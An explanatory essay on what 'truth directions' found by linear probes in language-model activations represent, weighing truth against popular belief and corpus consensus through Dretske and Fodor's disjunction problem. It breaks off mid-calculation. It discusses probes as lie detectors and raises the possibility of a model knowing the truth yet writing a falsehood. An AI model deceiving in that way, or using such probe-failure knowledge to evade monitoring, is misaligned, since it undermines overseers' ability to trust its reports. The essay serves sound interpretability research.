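# What a truth direction in a language model represents: informational theories of content and the disjunction problem

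## Truth directions and the question of what they represent

A truth direction is a direction in a large language model's internal activations along which true statements separate from false ones. Researchers look for one by feeding a model many short statements whose truth they already know, recording its activations for each, and searching for an axis with the true statements towards one end and the false ones towards the other. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, reported clear axes of this sort in Meta's LLaMA-2 models, and later studies have fitted them in Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen models. Much of the interest comes from the hope of a lie detector that could tell from a model's activations whether it treats a statement as true, whatever it writes.

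Calling the axis a truth direction assumes that it represents truth, which the measurements don't establish. Most widely held beliefs about everyday matters are true, and most obvious falsehoods have few believers. An axis that separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Japan" might therefore track truth, how widely a claim is believed, or a mixture of the two. The philosophers Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor worked on a similar problem in the 1980s, when they tried to explain what makes a brain state stand for one thing and not another.

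### Activations and probes

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. It first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of processing stages called layers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain that in every layer an attention step moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. The vector for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sport, and lose those of the animal once attention has brought in "baseball"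 from earlier in the text. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the last token's vector in the last layer. Given "New Orleans is in", it should assign "Louisiana" a high probability.

A model's activations are the vectors that its layers pass along. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, so a ten-token sentence gives 320 vectors. Researchers usually keep only the vector for the final token at a chosen layer. Attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the final position can collect information about the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark used the vector for the full stop at layer 15 of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. *Social Priors* (2026) used the vector for the last token at layer 49 of a larger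 model, Qwen3-32B.

A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction in that space is an arrow. Herrmann and Levinstein simplify the picture to two dimensions, where we can plot the points for many true and many false statements and see whether an arrow runs from the false cluster to the true one.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that finds such an arrow from labelled examples. Write $h_i$ for the activation of statement $i$, and let the label $y_i$ be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average activation of the training set from each $h_i$, which leaves $\tilde h_i$, and then fit a vector $w$ so that

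$$p(y_i = 1) = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde h_i), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

comes out near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector $w$ is the truth direction at that layer. The probe's boundary lies where $w \cdot \tilde h = 0$, and the direction "fires" for a statement when its activation falls on the true side of that boundary. The probe never receives the sentence itself, only the vector.

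Marks and Tegmark prefer a method that needs no fitting at all. Take the mean activation of the true statements, $\mu^+$, and the mean activation of the false ones, $\mu^-$, and subtract:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

Their reason is geometric. Suppose the activations also vary with a second feature whose direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression, the fitting procedure above, will tilt its direction away from the second feature, because the tilted direction separates the training points by a wider margin. The tilted direction classifies well but does not match the truth direction. The difference of means avoids this mistake when the second feature varies independently of truth in the training data.

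So far, "truth direction" has meant only whatever direction the labels produce. The reason to take the name more seriously is that the direction also works on material unlike its training set. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons of numbers, and in their larger models these probes classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy. Surface wording does not explain this kind of transfer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on only the words of statements about cities and their negations, then tested it on negated Spanish translations. It scored 0.50, which is chance, while the published probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99. The probes must be detecting something that the model adds to the words.

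A truth direction can represent something other than truth even when a probe scores almost perfectly on the statements used to build it. Poulis and colleagues found that in layers 4 to 10 of their Llama model, a direction fitted on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" classifies the negated sentences almost exactly backwards. This error disappears in the middle layers. A model has a separate direction at each layer, and "the truth direction" means one that a researcher has picked.

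### Four kinds of statement

Negation revealed the fault in the early layers because it separates two things that had occurred together in the training sentences. The same approach applies to popularity. We can sort statements by whether they are true and whether many people believe them. "Paris is in France" is true and widely believed, while "Goldfish can remember things for months" is true but believed by few people. "A goldfish forgets everything within seconds" is false but widely believed, and "Paris is in Japan" is false and believed by few people.

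Here is how three imaginary detectors would respond to them, each built to pick up one property perfectly.

| Statement | Detector of "true" | Detector of "widely believed" | Detector of "true or widely believed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular truth (Paris is in France) | fires | fires | fires |
| Little-believed truth (goldfish remember for months) | fires | does not fire | fires |
| Popular falsehood (goldfish forget within seconds) | does not fire | fires | fires |
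| Little-believed falsehood (Paris is in Japan) | does not fire | does not fire | does not fire |

The three columns match for the statements about Paris, and researchers fit probes on statements of this kind. Poulis and colleagues, for instance, still build their factual tasks from unambiguous sentences about which city is in which country.

A probe fitted only on popular truths and little-believed falsehoods cannot distinguish truth from popularity. Replacing the labels "true" and "false" with "widely believed" and "little believed" would leave every statement in the same group, so any fitting procedure would return the same direction.

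A little algebra shows what is at stake when this arrow later meets a goldfish. Suppose that a model marks truth along an arrow $u$ and popularity along an arrow $v$, so that, once the average is subtracted, a statement's activation is $t\,u + b\,v$. Here $t$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and $b$ is $+1$ for a widely believed statement and $-1$ otherwise. Popular truths sit at $u + v$ and little-believed falsehoods at $-u - v$. The difference of means is therefore $\theta = 2(u + v)$, an equal blend of the two features. Popular falsehoods sit at $-u + v$, and their score on this probe is

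$$\theta \cdot (-u + v) = 2\left(|v|^2 - |u|^2\right).$$

The direction fires for a popular falsehood exactly when the popularity arrow is longer than the truth arrow. If the truth arrow is longer, the direction fires instead for truths that few people believe. The training statements separate perfectly in both cases, so accuracy on them does not show which case holds. Real activations are far messier than this, but that does not supply the information missing from the labels.

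Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, because they used simple, uncontroversial statements, they "cannot disambiguate truth from closely related features" such as being commonly believed. They did rule out one similar feature, the probability of the text. In the largest LLaMA-2 model, truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.85 for their city sentences but −0.63 for the negated versions. The correlation reverses because the model rates "France" the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false. Negation therefore separates truth from probability but not from common belief, since anyone who believes that Paris is in France also disbelieves the negation.

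Herrmann and Levinstein explain why researchers have tended not to fit the probe on all four kinds. Training a probe requires settled, unambiguous claims that the model can be expected to get right, because a probe that fails on an obscure truth may do so only because the model doesn't know it. These requirements push the datasets towards facts that nearly everybody accepts, and on such facts many properties coincide with truth. Their examples include being true and easy to verify online, being true and believed by most Westerners, and being accepted by the scientific community. Other researchers have raised the same worry about their own probes. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) warns that probes might pick up which beliefs are commonly held, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that a probe trained on plain facts may capture a different property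 when applied to falsehoods that people of a past era believed.

Popular falsehoods are a practical concern as well as a convenient test case, since models are known to repeat them. *TruthfulQA* (2021) measured how often they do, using 817 questions in 38 categories. The best model of the time, a version of GPT-3, gave false but informative answers to 42% of the questions, against 6% for people, and many of those answers mimicked common misconceptions. A lie detector that actually detected how popular a claim is would miss such answers.

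A language model learns from texts, so its activations could have been shaped by the corpus consensus, meaning what its training texts mostly assert, whether or not it is true, rather than by what most people believe. The two can differ. For example, many people think that goldfish have almost no memory, but a good share of the written sentences on the subject were written to correct this belief.

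### Content and misrepresentation

Testing a direction on all four kinds of statement will show when it fires, but whether it fires correctly depends on its content. The content of a state is how it represents the world as being, which determines what would make it correct or incorrect. In David Papineau's example from *Teleosemantics*, the thought that Elvis Presley once visited Paris is true if Elvis did once go there and false otherwise. Content has a physical carrier, such as sound waves for a spoken sentence or some arrangement of neurons for a thought. For a truth direction, the carrier is an activation lying on one side of a boundary. The content at issue is that of the activation, not of the sentence the model is reading. When the direction fires for "Paris is in France", the natural candidate for its content is "this statement is true", but it could instead be "this statement is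 widely believed" or "this statement is true or widely believed".

Engineers often use the word "representation" without settling any of this. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, observe that in machine learning it usually means an internal encoding that a model can use. Philosophers require more of a representation than that it correlates with something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates two questions: why a state has any content at all, and why it has that content rather than another. Calling a direction a "truth direction" skips the second question, although some answers to it also bear on the first.

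Many philosophers hold that a state represents something only if it can also misrepresent, which means that it can occur when its content does not hold. The idea goes back to a distinction Grice drew in *Meaning* (1957) between two uses of the word "mean". "Those spots mean measles" is true only if the patient has measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus, however, can mean that the bus is full even when the conductor has made a mistake and it isn't. Grice called the meaning of the spots natural and the meaning of the rings nonnatural. Sentences and thoughts have nonnatural meaning, since they can be meaningful and false.

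Dretske defined natural meaning precisely and called it indication. A state of type R indicates a condition C if C holds and the probability of C, given R and certain background conditions, is one. The background conditions matter because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* notes, the rings in a stump give a tree's age only if no season was so bad that the tree failed to grow a ring. False indication is impossible by definition. Indication also doesn't require a mind. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that smoke carries information about fire even without a cognitive system nearby, whereas a representation requires a system that uses the state in ways sensitive to what it is about.

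Suppose a truth direction activates on the statement "A goldfish forgets everything within seconds". The activation cannot indicate that the statement is true, because the statement is false. The model has made a mistake if the direction's content is "this statement is true", but not if its content is "widely believed" or "true or widely believed". The activation is the same on all three readings, so it cannot by itself settle which one is correct. Any theory that starts from causes and correlations has difficulty explaining error, a difficulty Fodor named the disjunction problem.

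Theories of content disagree about which facts determine what a truth direction represents, and none is generally accepted. On a purely statistical theory, content depends on what the state covaries with, so the relevant evidence is how the direction responds to all four kinds of statement. On Dretske's later theory, content depends on what the state came to indicate during a period of learning. On Fodor's, it depends on whether popular falsehoods would still activate the direction if truths did not, and whether truths would still activate it if popular falsehoods did not. A training run in which researchers plant false claims comes closer to testing these counterfactuals than any survey of a finished model. On use theories, content depends on what the rest of the model does with the direction once it is active.

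## The disjunction problem and popular falsehoods

On a causal theory of content, a state represents whatever causes it. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, argued that such theories have great trouble allowing for mistakes. He still thought that something along causal lines was the best hope of explaining how thoughts can be about things, and he wanted to state the awkward consequences openly.

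### The dog and the fox

Fodor argued with the letters S and T, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a person who mistakes a fox for a dog. Some state X in the person's brain occurs when a dog is in view, and occasionally when a fox is in view, far off or in poor light. We want to say that X means "dog" and that the fox has caused an error. A causal theorist who tries to say this faces the following argument.

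1. What X represents depends on what its occurrences correlate with.
2. Dogs produce X, and so do some foxes. If foxes never did, there would be no error to explain.
3. X correlates better with "dog or fox" than with "dog", because "dog or fox" covers the occurrences that "dog" leaves out.
4. So X means "dog or fox".
5. The animal in view is a dog or a fox, so X is correct and the person has made no mistake.

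The same reasoning applies to things other than foxes. If a cat on a dark night also produces X, the theorist can add cats to the list. *Covariance II*, a book chapter on Fodor's theory, draws the general conclusion that "misrepresentation is always upstaged by a redescription of the alleged content."

The problem remains even if no fox has come along yet. Fodor points out that what would produce a state counts as well as what has produced it. He cites Dretske's own view of a person whose planet has two kinds of liquid that pass for water, which is that the person's concept covers both kinds even if they learned it from samples of only one.

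An obvious repair is to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as daylight and close range. Fodor accepts that this works for instruments. When a voltmeter with corroded terminals reads zero, we say that the reading is wrong, not that it correctly indicates "no voltage or corroded terminals", because we know what a voltmeter is for. The diameter of a coin in someone's pocket varies with both the air temperature and the owner's body temperature. But the coin isn't for measuring either, so nothing makes one of them what its diameter represents and the other a mere disturbance.

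### The same argument for a truth direction

The same problem can arise if X is a truth direction, with true statements in place of dogs and popular falsehoods in place of foxes. Suppose the direction fires on "Paris is in France" but also on "A goldfish forgets everything within seconds" and other popular falsehoods. Its firing then correlates with "this statement is true", but it correlates better with "this statement is true or widely believed". If a representation's content is whatever it correlates with best, the direction represents the disjunction "true or widely believed". This case is hypothetical, and how often real truth directions fire on popular falsehoods is an empirical question.

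It would then be correct on every popular falsehood, since each is widely believed. A researcher could test the direction on a thousand misconceptions, see it fire on all of them and find no errors. It could still err by firing on a little-believed falsehood such as "Paris is in Japan". But if it fired on many of those, they would presumably have something in common, and we could add that to the disjunction too.

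The appeal to normal conditions is weaker here than it was for the fox, because nothing corresponds to the bad light. The sentence about goldfish is short and clear, and the model processes it like any other. It also isn't obvious that a truth direction has a purpose. Researchers build a probe to detect truth, but that doesn't give a purpose to the activations the probe reads. The direction may be more like the coin than the voltmeter. Dretske looked for the missing purpose in learning, while Fodor later answered the disjunction problem by arguing that some causes of a state depend on others.

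### Rival contents

Besides "true or widely believed", corpus consensus is a serious candidate for what a truth direction represents. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that models encode as "consistency with the majority of examples in the training data". By that definition, a falsehood that most texts repeat counts as true.

A direction might instead represent what a reliable source would say. Encyclopedias and social media posts differ in style as well as accuracy, so a model could sort statements by the kind of writer who would make them. The same paper cites work that links truthful behaviour to "personas" of this kind, and reports that with enough training models also acquire a truth dimension that doesn't depend on vocabulary. That counts against the simplest version of this hypothesis, in which the direction responds only to encyclopedic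 wording, but a model could still represent what a reliable source would assert in any wording.

The last candidate is probable text. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* notes that truth probes may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief.

Any two of these candidates differ on at least one of the five statements in the table below. "Yes" means that a direction with that content should fire on the statement.

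| Statement | True | Widely believed | True or widely believed | Corpus consensus | Reliable source | Probable text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish can remember things for months | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | unclear |
| A goldfish forgets everything within seconds | no | yes | yes | no | no | unclear |
| An obscure misattributed quotation, copied on thousands of web pages and corrected by one historian | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
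| Paris is not in France | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Humans have 46 chromosomes, for a model trained only on text from before 1956 | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |

The corpus consensus entries in the two goldfish rows are correct only if most writing on the subject corrects the misconception. If most of it repeats the misconception, the entries become "no" in the first row and "yes" in the second. The chromosome row is based on a real mistake: biologists gave the number of human chromosomes as 48 until a new count in 1956.

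Only the chromosome row separates "true" from "what a reliable source would say". Such cases are hard to find because researchers use reliable sources to determine which statements are true. They can label a case where the sources were wrong only after the sources have been corrected, and they then need a model whose training text ends before the correction.

"Widely believed" and "true or widely believed" differ only on truths that few people believe. Adding misconceptions to a set of ordinary facts can show that a direction isn't tracking truth alone, but not which of these two contents it has. To tell them apart, a study must also include statements like "Goldfish can remember things for months". If the direction fires on such a statement, that is strong evidence against "widely believed", but if it doesn't, the reason may be either that few people believe the claim or that the model never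 learned it.

The negation of a popular falsehood is always a truth that few people believe, because people who believe the falsehood don't also believe its negation. For example, people who believe that a goldfish forgets everything within seconds don't believe that it doesn't. A direction that represents truth should fire only on the negation, one that represents popularity only on the original, and one that represents "true or widely believed" on both, although the two statements contradict each other. The test has to use a layer where the direction handles negation properly, since otherwise firing on both may only mean that the probe is badly fitted.

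More candidates will probably appear as models grow. Landau and Keren discuss a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible accidental correlations between a model's activations and outside properties increases with model size.

### Texts between the model and the world

When a person sees a dog, light from the dog forms an image on the retina, and the image causes X. Every X caused by a dog in this way is also caused by a retinal image of a dog, so a causal theory must explain why X means "dog" and not "retinal image of a dog". This is the distality problem. It would remain even for someone who never mistook a fox for a dog, because the dog and the image are links in the same causal chain.

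The causal chain is longer for a language model. People observe how goldfish behave, or hear about it, and some of them write about it. Training adjusts the model to fit the writing. Much later, someone enters a statement about goldfish, and the tokens produce an activation. Any influence the fish had on that activation came earlier, through the texts.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) treats this "text-boundedness" as the main obstacle to holding that models represent things in the world and not just "shallow" facts about language. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that nothing guarantees that a model stays in contact with reality, because it has access to truths about the world only through the people who supply its training text and feedback, and they can easily distort those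 truths.

But a state can represent the world without a guarantee that its content is true. Eyes can also mislead, and any state that can misrepresent lacks that guarantee by definition. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* takes the more hopeful view that text-only models may well represent the world, if the structure of their internal states corresponds to the structure of some part of it and that correspondence plays the right role in the model. On that view, whether a model represents the world is an empirical question.

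If a direction responds in the same way to a fact however someone words it, it doesn't represent any particular wording. Marks and Tegmark's probes, which transferred from comparisons of numbers to the meanings of Spanish words, pass that sort of test. Researchers can't vary the training corpus in the same way in a finished model, because the same corpus shaped all of its activations. Truth and corpus consensus differ only where most texts are wrong, so a popular falsehood that most texts repeat tests distality as well as disjunction.

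### Errors that repeat

The fox deceives someone only occasionally, but a truth direction that fires on the goldfish sentence will fire on it every time. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that regular errors raise a separate problem. A state reliably misrepresents when it represents things as having a property that most or all of them lack, and would make the same error again in the same circumstances. Her main example is colour. Perhaps nothing is really coloured, and our experience of a tomato as red is always false, even though it tracks something real about the tomato's surface.

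To solve the disjunction problem, a theory only has to allow for occasional errors. The usual strategy is to identify the conditions in which a state acquires its content and attribute errors to other conditions. This doesn't work for colour, because if we are wrong about colour, we are wrong even in daylight and with healthy eyes. The error is even useful, since a false but consistent impression of red still helps someone find a red car in a car park. A theory that ties content to what a state tracks therefore has to conclude that colour experience correctly represents properties of surfaces. Mendelovici objects that a theory of representation shouldn't settle whether tomatoes are coloured.

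Popular falsehoods mostly pose the disjunction problem. If a truth direction represents truth, it is right about most of the everyday statements on which it fires, so it doesn't fit the definition of reliable misrepresentation. Its errors are closer to what Mendelovici calls illusions, which recur predictably in a system that is usually right. But as with colour, they are hard to explain because nothing has gone wrong in the model when the direction fires. A solution that only explains errors made in poor viewing conditions won't cover them.

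Herrmann and Levinstein observe that, because developers control a model's evidence, they could in principle trick it into having terrible beliefs. Suppose a model is trained on texts whose claims are mostly false, and one of its directions is active for whatever those texts assert. If that direction represents truth, it reliably misrepresents. On a theory that ties content to tracking, the direction instead means "asserted in the corpus" and is nearly always right.

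Mendelovici also explains how we could have evidence against such a verdict. People can recognise a dictionary in a dark room by its weight, yet they may wrongly infer that it would be hard to lift on the moon. One explanation is that the feeling of heaviness tracks a relation between the book and the Earth, which is why recognition succeeds, but represents heaviness as a property of the book alone, which is why the inference fails. We could run a similar test with the popular falsehood about goldfish. A model that takes the claim to be true should infer that nobody could train a goldfish to press a lever, whereas a model that takes it to be merely widespread should infer only that many people would be surprised to see a goldfish do so.

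### When a state counts as a belief

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* offers three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, and a test for each.

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property. The test is whether a probe can recover the property for inputs outside its training set.
- **Use.** The model uses that information to perform its task. Researchers alter an activation so that probes become less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give the same answers as before. The output should get worse in a way that makes sense for that property.
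- **Misrepresentation.** An activation can get the property wrong. Researchers alter a suspect activation so that probes read the correct value from it, again leaving other properties alone. If the activation was wrong, the output should improve.

Harding gives the example of a model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it has classified "waltzes" as a verb. If shifting the activation towards "noun" makes the model more likely to accept the sentence, the original activation misrepresented the word.

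Suppose a model says a goldfish's memory lasts a few seconds, and its truth direction fires on this popular falsehood. Researchers push the activation to the false side, and the answer changes to "months". If they score answers for truth, the output has improved and the first activation was a misrepresentation. But the model's original training scored it on predicting text. If most texts repeat the falsehood, the same push makes its predictions worse, and by that score there was no error to correct. Harding makes representation relative to a task that the researcher stipulates, so the choice of task can decide whether the direction represents "true" or "corpus consensus" before the experiment begins. She acknowledges that her conditions do little to explain what makes content determinate. She also allows that there may be no fact about which of two correlated properties the activations represent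 if nobody can alter the information about one without altering the information about the other.

Herrmann and Levinstein ask the narrower question of when an internal state is enough like a belief for the word to be useful. They give four conditions, and a state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy.** The state is right about statements that the model can be expected to get right.
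- **Coherence.** It respects logic and meaning. Its verdicts on a claim and its negation should be opposite, and its verdicts on two paraphrases should agree.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the state works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use.** The model relies on the state, as it would on a belief, in working out what to write.

They concede that accuracy and coherence don't rule out every alternative to truth, since "believed by most Westerners" can satisfy both. "True or widely believed" fails coherence on every popular falsehood. For example, a direction with that content would fire both on the claim that a goldfish forgets everything within seconds, which is widely believed, and on its negation, which is true. A direction could still have this disjunctive content, but it would be a poor candidate for belief.

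Herrmann and Levinstein omit Harding's misrepresentation condition as redundant, because a model that represents truth could always assign a claim the wrong truth value. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it too, because representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain behaviour. Both arguments may be sound as far as they go, but the first assumes that the model represents truth. If we don't know whether a direction represents truth or popularity, we don't know which of its firings are errors, and we can't assume that error is possible.

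If the direction represents truth and meets the other conditions, the model has a false belief about goldfish, so we should expect it to give bad answers to related questions, and we could try to correct the belief with evidence. If the direction represents what is widely believed, its firing accurately reflects people's opinions but doesn't show what the model itself believes about goldfish. The difference matters most when a model writes that goldfish forget everything within seconds. We would call this an honest mistake if we read the direction as "true", but if we read it as "widely believed", we couldn't rule out that the model had the right information and wrote the falsehood anyway.

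## Statistical theories of content, with a worked example

Fodor's argument that a state caused by dogs and a few foxes means "dog or fox" rests on the premise that the state correlates better with "dog or fox" than with "dog". Whether it does depends on what "correlates" means. If it means that "dog or fox" is more probable than "dog" when the state occurs, the premise follows from the laws of probability. On statisticians' measure of correlation, however, a state can correlate better with "dog" alone. Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* (2019) therefore tests many measures to see which, if any, could give a state a content that allows it to sometimes misrepresent what is there.

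### A direction and 1,000 statements

The measures are easier to compare on one set of numbers. Suppose researchers test a truth direction on 1,000 statements and get these results.

| Kind of statement | Number | Direction fires on | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular truths | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| Little-believed truths | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Popular falsehoods | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Little-believed falsehoods | 400 | 20 | 5% |

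The direction fires on 530 statements in all. For any candidate content $C$, we can calculate three statistics.

The probability of $C$ given firing is the share of firings for which $C$ holds. Of the 530 statements that set off the direction, 440 are true, so the probability of "true" given firing is 440/530, or 0.83.

The direction fires on 440 of the 500 true statements, so the reverse probability, that of firing given $C$, is 0.88.

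The correlation coefficient compares how often $C$ and firing occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$r = \frac{P(C \text{ and fires}) - P(C)\,P(\text{fires})}{\sqrt{P(C)\,P(\text{not } C)\,P(\text{fires})\,P(\text{does not fire})}}$$

The correlation is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together. For "true" it is $(0.44 - 0.5 \times 0.53)/\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.53 \times 0.47}$, or 0.70.

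| Candidate content | Probability given firing | Probability of firing | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Widely believed | 0.85 | **0.90** | 0.74 |
| True or widely believed | **0.96** | 0.85 | **0.79** |

So the statistics disagree, and "true" does not come top on any of them.

Given that the direction fires, a wider content is always at least as probable as a narrower one it includes, and Fodor's argument relies on this bias. An even wider candidate, such as "this is a statement", has a probability of 1.

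The probability of firing has the opposite bias, toward narrower contents. If the only candidates are "true" and "true or widely believed", "true" scores higher, 0.88 to 0.85, because the disjunction includes the popular falsehoods, on which the direction fires only 70% of the time. This doesn't solve the disjunction problem, because "widely believed" would score higher than "true", at 0.90, if we added it to the list. "True and widely believed" would score higher than both, at 0.95, and we could go on to narrower and narrower groups until we reached one on which the direction always fires.

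The philosopher Robert Rupert proposed a theory of this second type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a mental symbol that occurs in four of six encounters with one kind of thing, three of three with a second kind and one of four with a third. The symbol stands for the second kind, which triggers it most efficiently, although the first kind triggers it most often. Rupert avoids the slide by applying the theory only to natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances. "Fox at a distance on a dark night" isn't a natural kind, so a symbol can't mean it. The same restriction would probably remove "true or widely believed". It would not help decide between "true" and "widely believed", because if one of these counts as a natural kind, it is hard to see why the other wouldn't.

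### Why Dretske required certainty

Dretske's theory of information predates these proposals and is much stricter. He set it out in a 1981 book, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, and Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarises it. A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ if and only if

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1,$$

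where $k$ is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. For example, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading makes this certain. The second condition means that the signal has to add something: if the receiver already knew about the petrol, the gauge would carry no news of it.

A threshold of 0.9 or 0.95 would be easier to meet, but Dretske gave three reasons for rejecting any threshold below 1. One is that a signal could then carry two pieces of information separately without carrying them together. In our example, with a threshold of 0.8, a firing would carry the information that the statement is true (0.83) and the information that it is widely believed (0.85), but not the information that it is both, since only 380 of the 530 firings are on popular truths (0.72).

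Dretske's next reason is the principle that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. He called this the xerox principle, because a perfect copy of a perfect copy loses nothing. With a lower threshold, every link in a chain could pass while the chain as a whole failed. A fact reaches a model's activations through many links, including texts and training. If five links each preserve the truth 95% of the time, the overall probability could be only about 0.77.

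Dretske also thought that any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would cut the tie between information and knowledge. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know that it is red, even though it probably is.

On this definition, the direction in our example carries none of the three candidate pieces of information. It fires on 20 falsehoods that few people believe, so even "true or widely believed" has a probability of only 0.96 when the direction fires. Critics have long complained that the definition excludes nearly everything. Stegmann, in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, lists several who point out that one event rarely, if ever, makes another certain.

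Dretske replied that we always calculate such probabilities against a background that we treat as fixed. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken, but when we infer the voltage from the needle, we set the probability of a weak spring at zero. He called these fixed features channel conditions and admitted that choosing them involves "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element". This reply might justify ignoring the possibility of a faulty computer chip, but like the appeal to normal conditions, it doesn't help with popular falsehoods.

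Lowering the threshold would not single out "true" either, because "true or widely believed" passes any threshold that "true" passes. All three candidates pass at 0.8, and only the disjunction passes at 0.9.

Even a truth direction that fired only on truths would carry many pieces of information. A signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, and that it is a circle or a square. Likewise, the direction would carry the information that a statement is true or widely believed. Information alone therefore doesn't determine a single content. According to Roche and Sober, Dretske also required, roughly, that the content be the most specific thing the signal makes certain, which here would be "true" rather than "true or widely believed". This still leaves no room for error, because a signal can't be wrong about what it makes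 certain, so Dretske added a learning period, after which errors become possible.

### The eight theories

Roche and Sober consider theories that do without such additions. These "purely probabilistic" theories derive a state's content only from a list of its possible causes and the probabilities connecting the state with each. The probabilities must be objective features of the world rather than anyone's degrees of belief, because the theories are supposed to explain what gives beliefs their content.

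They start with eight such theories. For each, the next table gives the condition $C$ must meet to be the content, and the result for our 1,000 statements with the candidates "true", "widely believed" and "true or widely believed". "Highest" means higher than for any rival candidate.

| Condition on $C$ | Handles disjunction? | Handles distality? | Content in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P(C \mid \text{fires}) = 1$ | no | no | none |
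| $P(\text{fires} \mid C) = 1$ | yes | no | none |
| $P(C \mid \text{fires}) > P(C)$ | yes | no | all three |
| $P(\text{fires} \mid C) > P(\text{fires})$ | yes | no | all three |
| $P(C \mid \text{fires})$ is highest | no | yes | true or widely believed |
| $P(\text{fires} \mid C)$ is highest | yes | no | widely believed |
| $P(C \mid \text{fires}) - P(C)$ is highest | yes | no | true or widely believed |
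| $P(\text{fires} \mid C) - P(\text{fires})$ is highest | yes | no | widely believed |

Roche and Sober note that the conditions in the third and fourth rows are equivalent, because firing makes $C$ more likely exactly when $C$ makes firing more likely. They treat the last condition as a separate theory, but it always gives the same result as the one two rows above it, because subtracting the same number, $P(\text{fires})$, from every candidate's score doesn't change which is highest.

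A "yes" in the disjunction column means only that there is some possible set of probabilities on which the theory gives a state the content X, and neither Y nor "X or Y", where X and Y never hold together and the state sometimes occurs with each. Because this test is so weak, Roche and Sober call failing it a death blow and passing it a minor victory. "True" and "widely believed" overlap, so to fit the test we have to take X as "true" and Y as "false but widely believed". "X or Y" is then equivalent to "true or widely believed".

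Most of the yeses depend on an odd set of probabilities, in which X always produces the state but Y makes the state less likely than it would otherwise be. Foxes don't fit this pattern, because a fox in poor light makes a dog-thought more likely than an empty field does. Popular falsehoods in our example don't fit it either, because the direction fires on 70% of them and on only 53% of statements overall.

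This matters a great deal for the seventh condition, which measures how much firing raises the probability of each candidate. Because X and Y never hold together, the rise for "X or Y" is the sum of the separate rises:

$$P(X \text{ or } Y \mid \text{fires}) - P(X \text{ or } Y) = \big[P(X \mid \text{fires}) - P(X)\big] + \big[P(Y \mid \text{fires}) - P(Y)\big]$$

In our example the rise is 0.330 for "true" and 0.032 for "false but widely believed", so it is 0.362 for the disjunction. The disjunction has a larger rise than "true" exactly when popular falsehoods activate the direction more often than the average statement does, which an experimenter can check.

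Roche and Sober are unclear about what counts as a "distinct" proposition. Four of the theories require $C$ to score higher than any distinct proposition, and a footnote defines "distinct" as logically independent. "True" implies "true or widely believed", so the two are not independent, and on a literal reading the theories would never compare them. But Roche and Sober do compare them in their appendix. The appendix must reflect what they meant, because the literal reading would undo several of their results. In our example, it would make each of the four theories assign the direction two contents, because "widely believed" would score higher than "true", and "true or widely believed" is not independent of either of the other two propositions.

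### Near causes and hybrid theories

The distality column concerns chains of causes, where a theory has to choose the dog over the retinal image that the dog produces. Nearly all of the theories fail, and a version of the problem with texts in place of retinal images shows why. Suppose that a direction fires on 90% of the claims that most training texts assert and 10% of other claims, whatever the facts. Suppose also that most texts assert 95% of truths. Then the direction fires on

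$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.86$$

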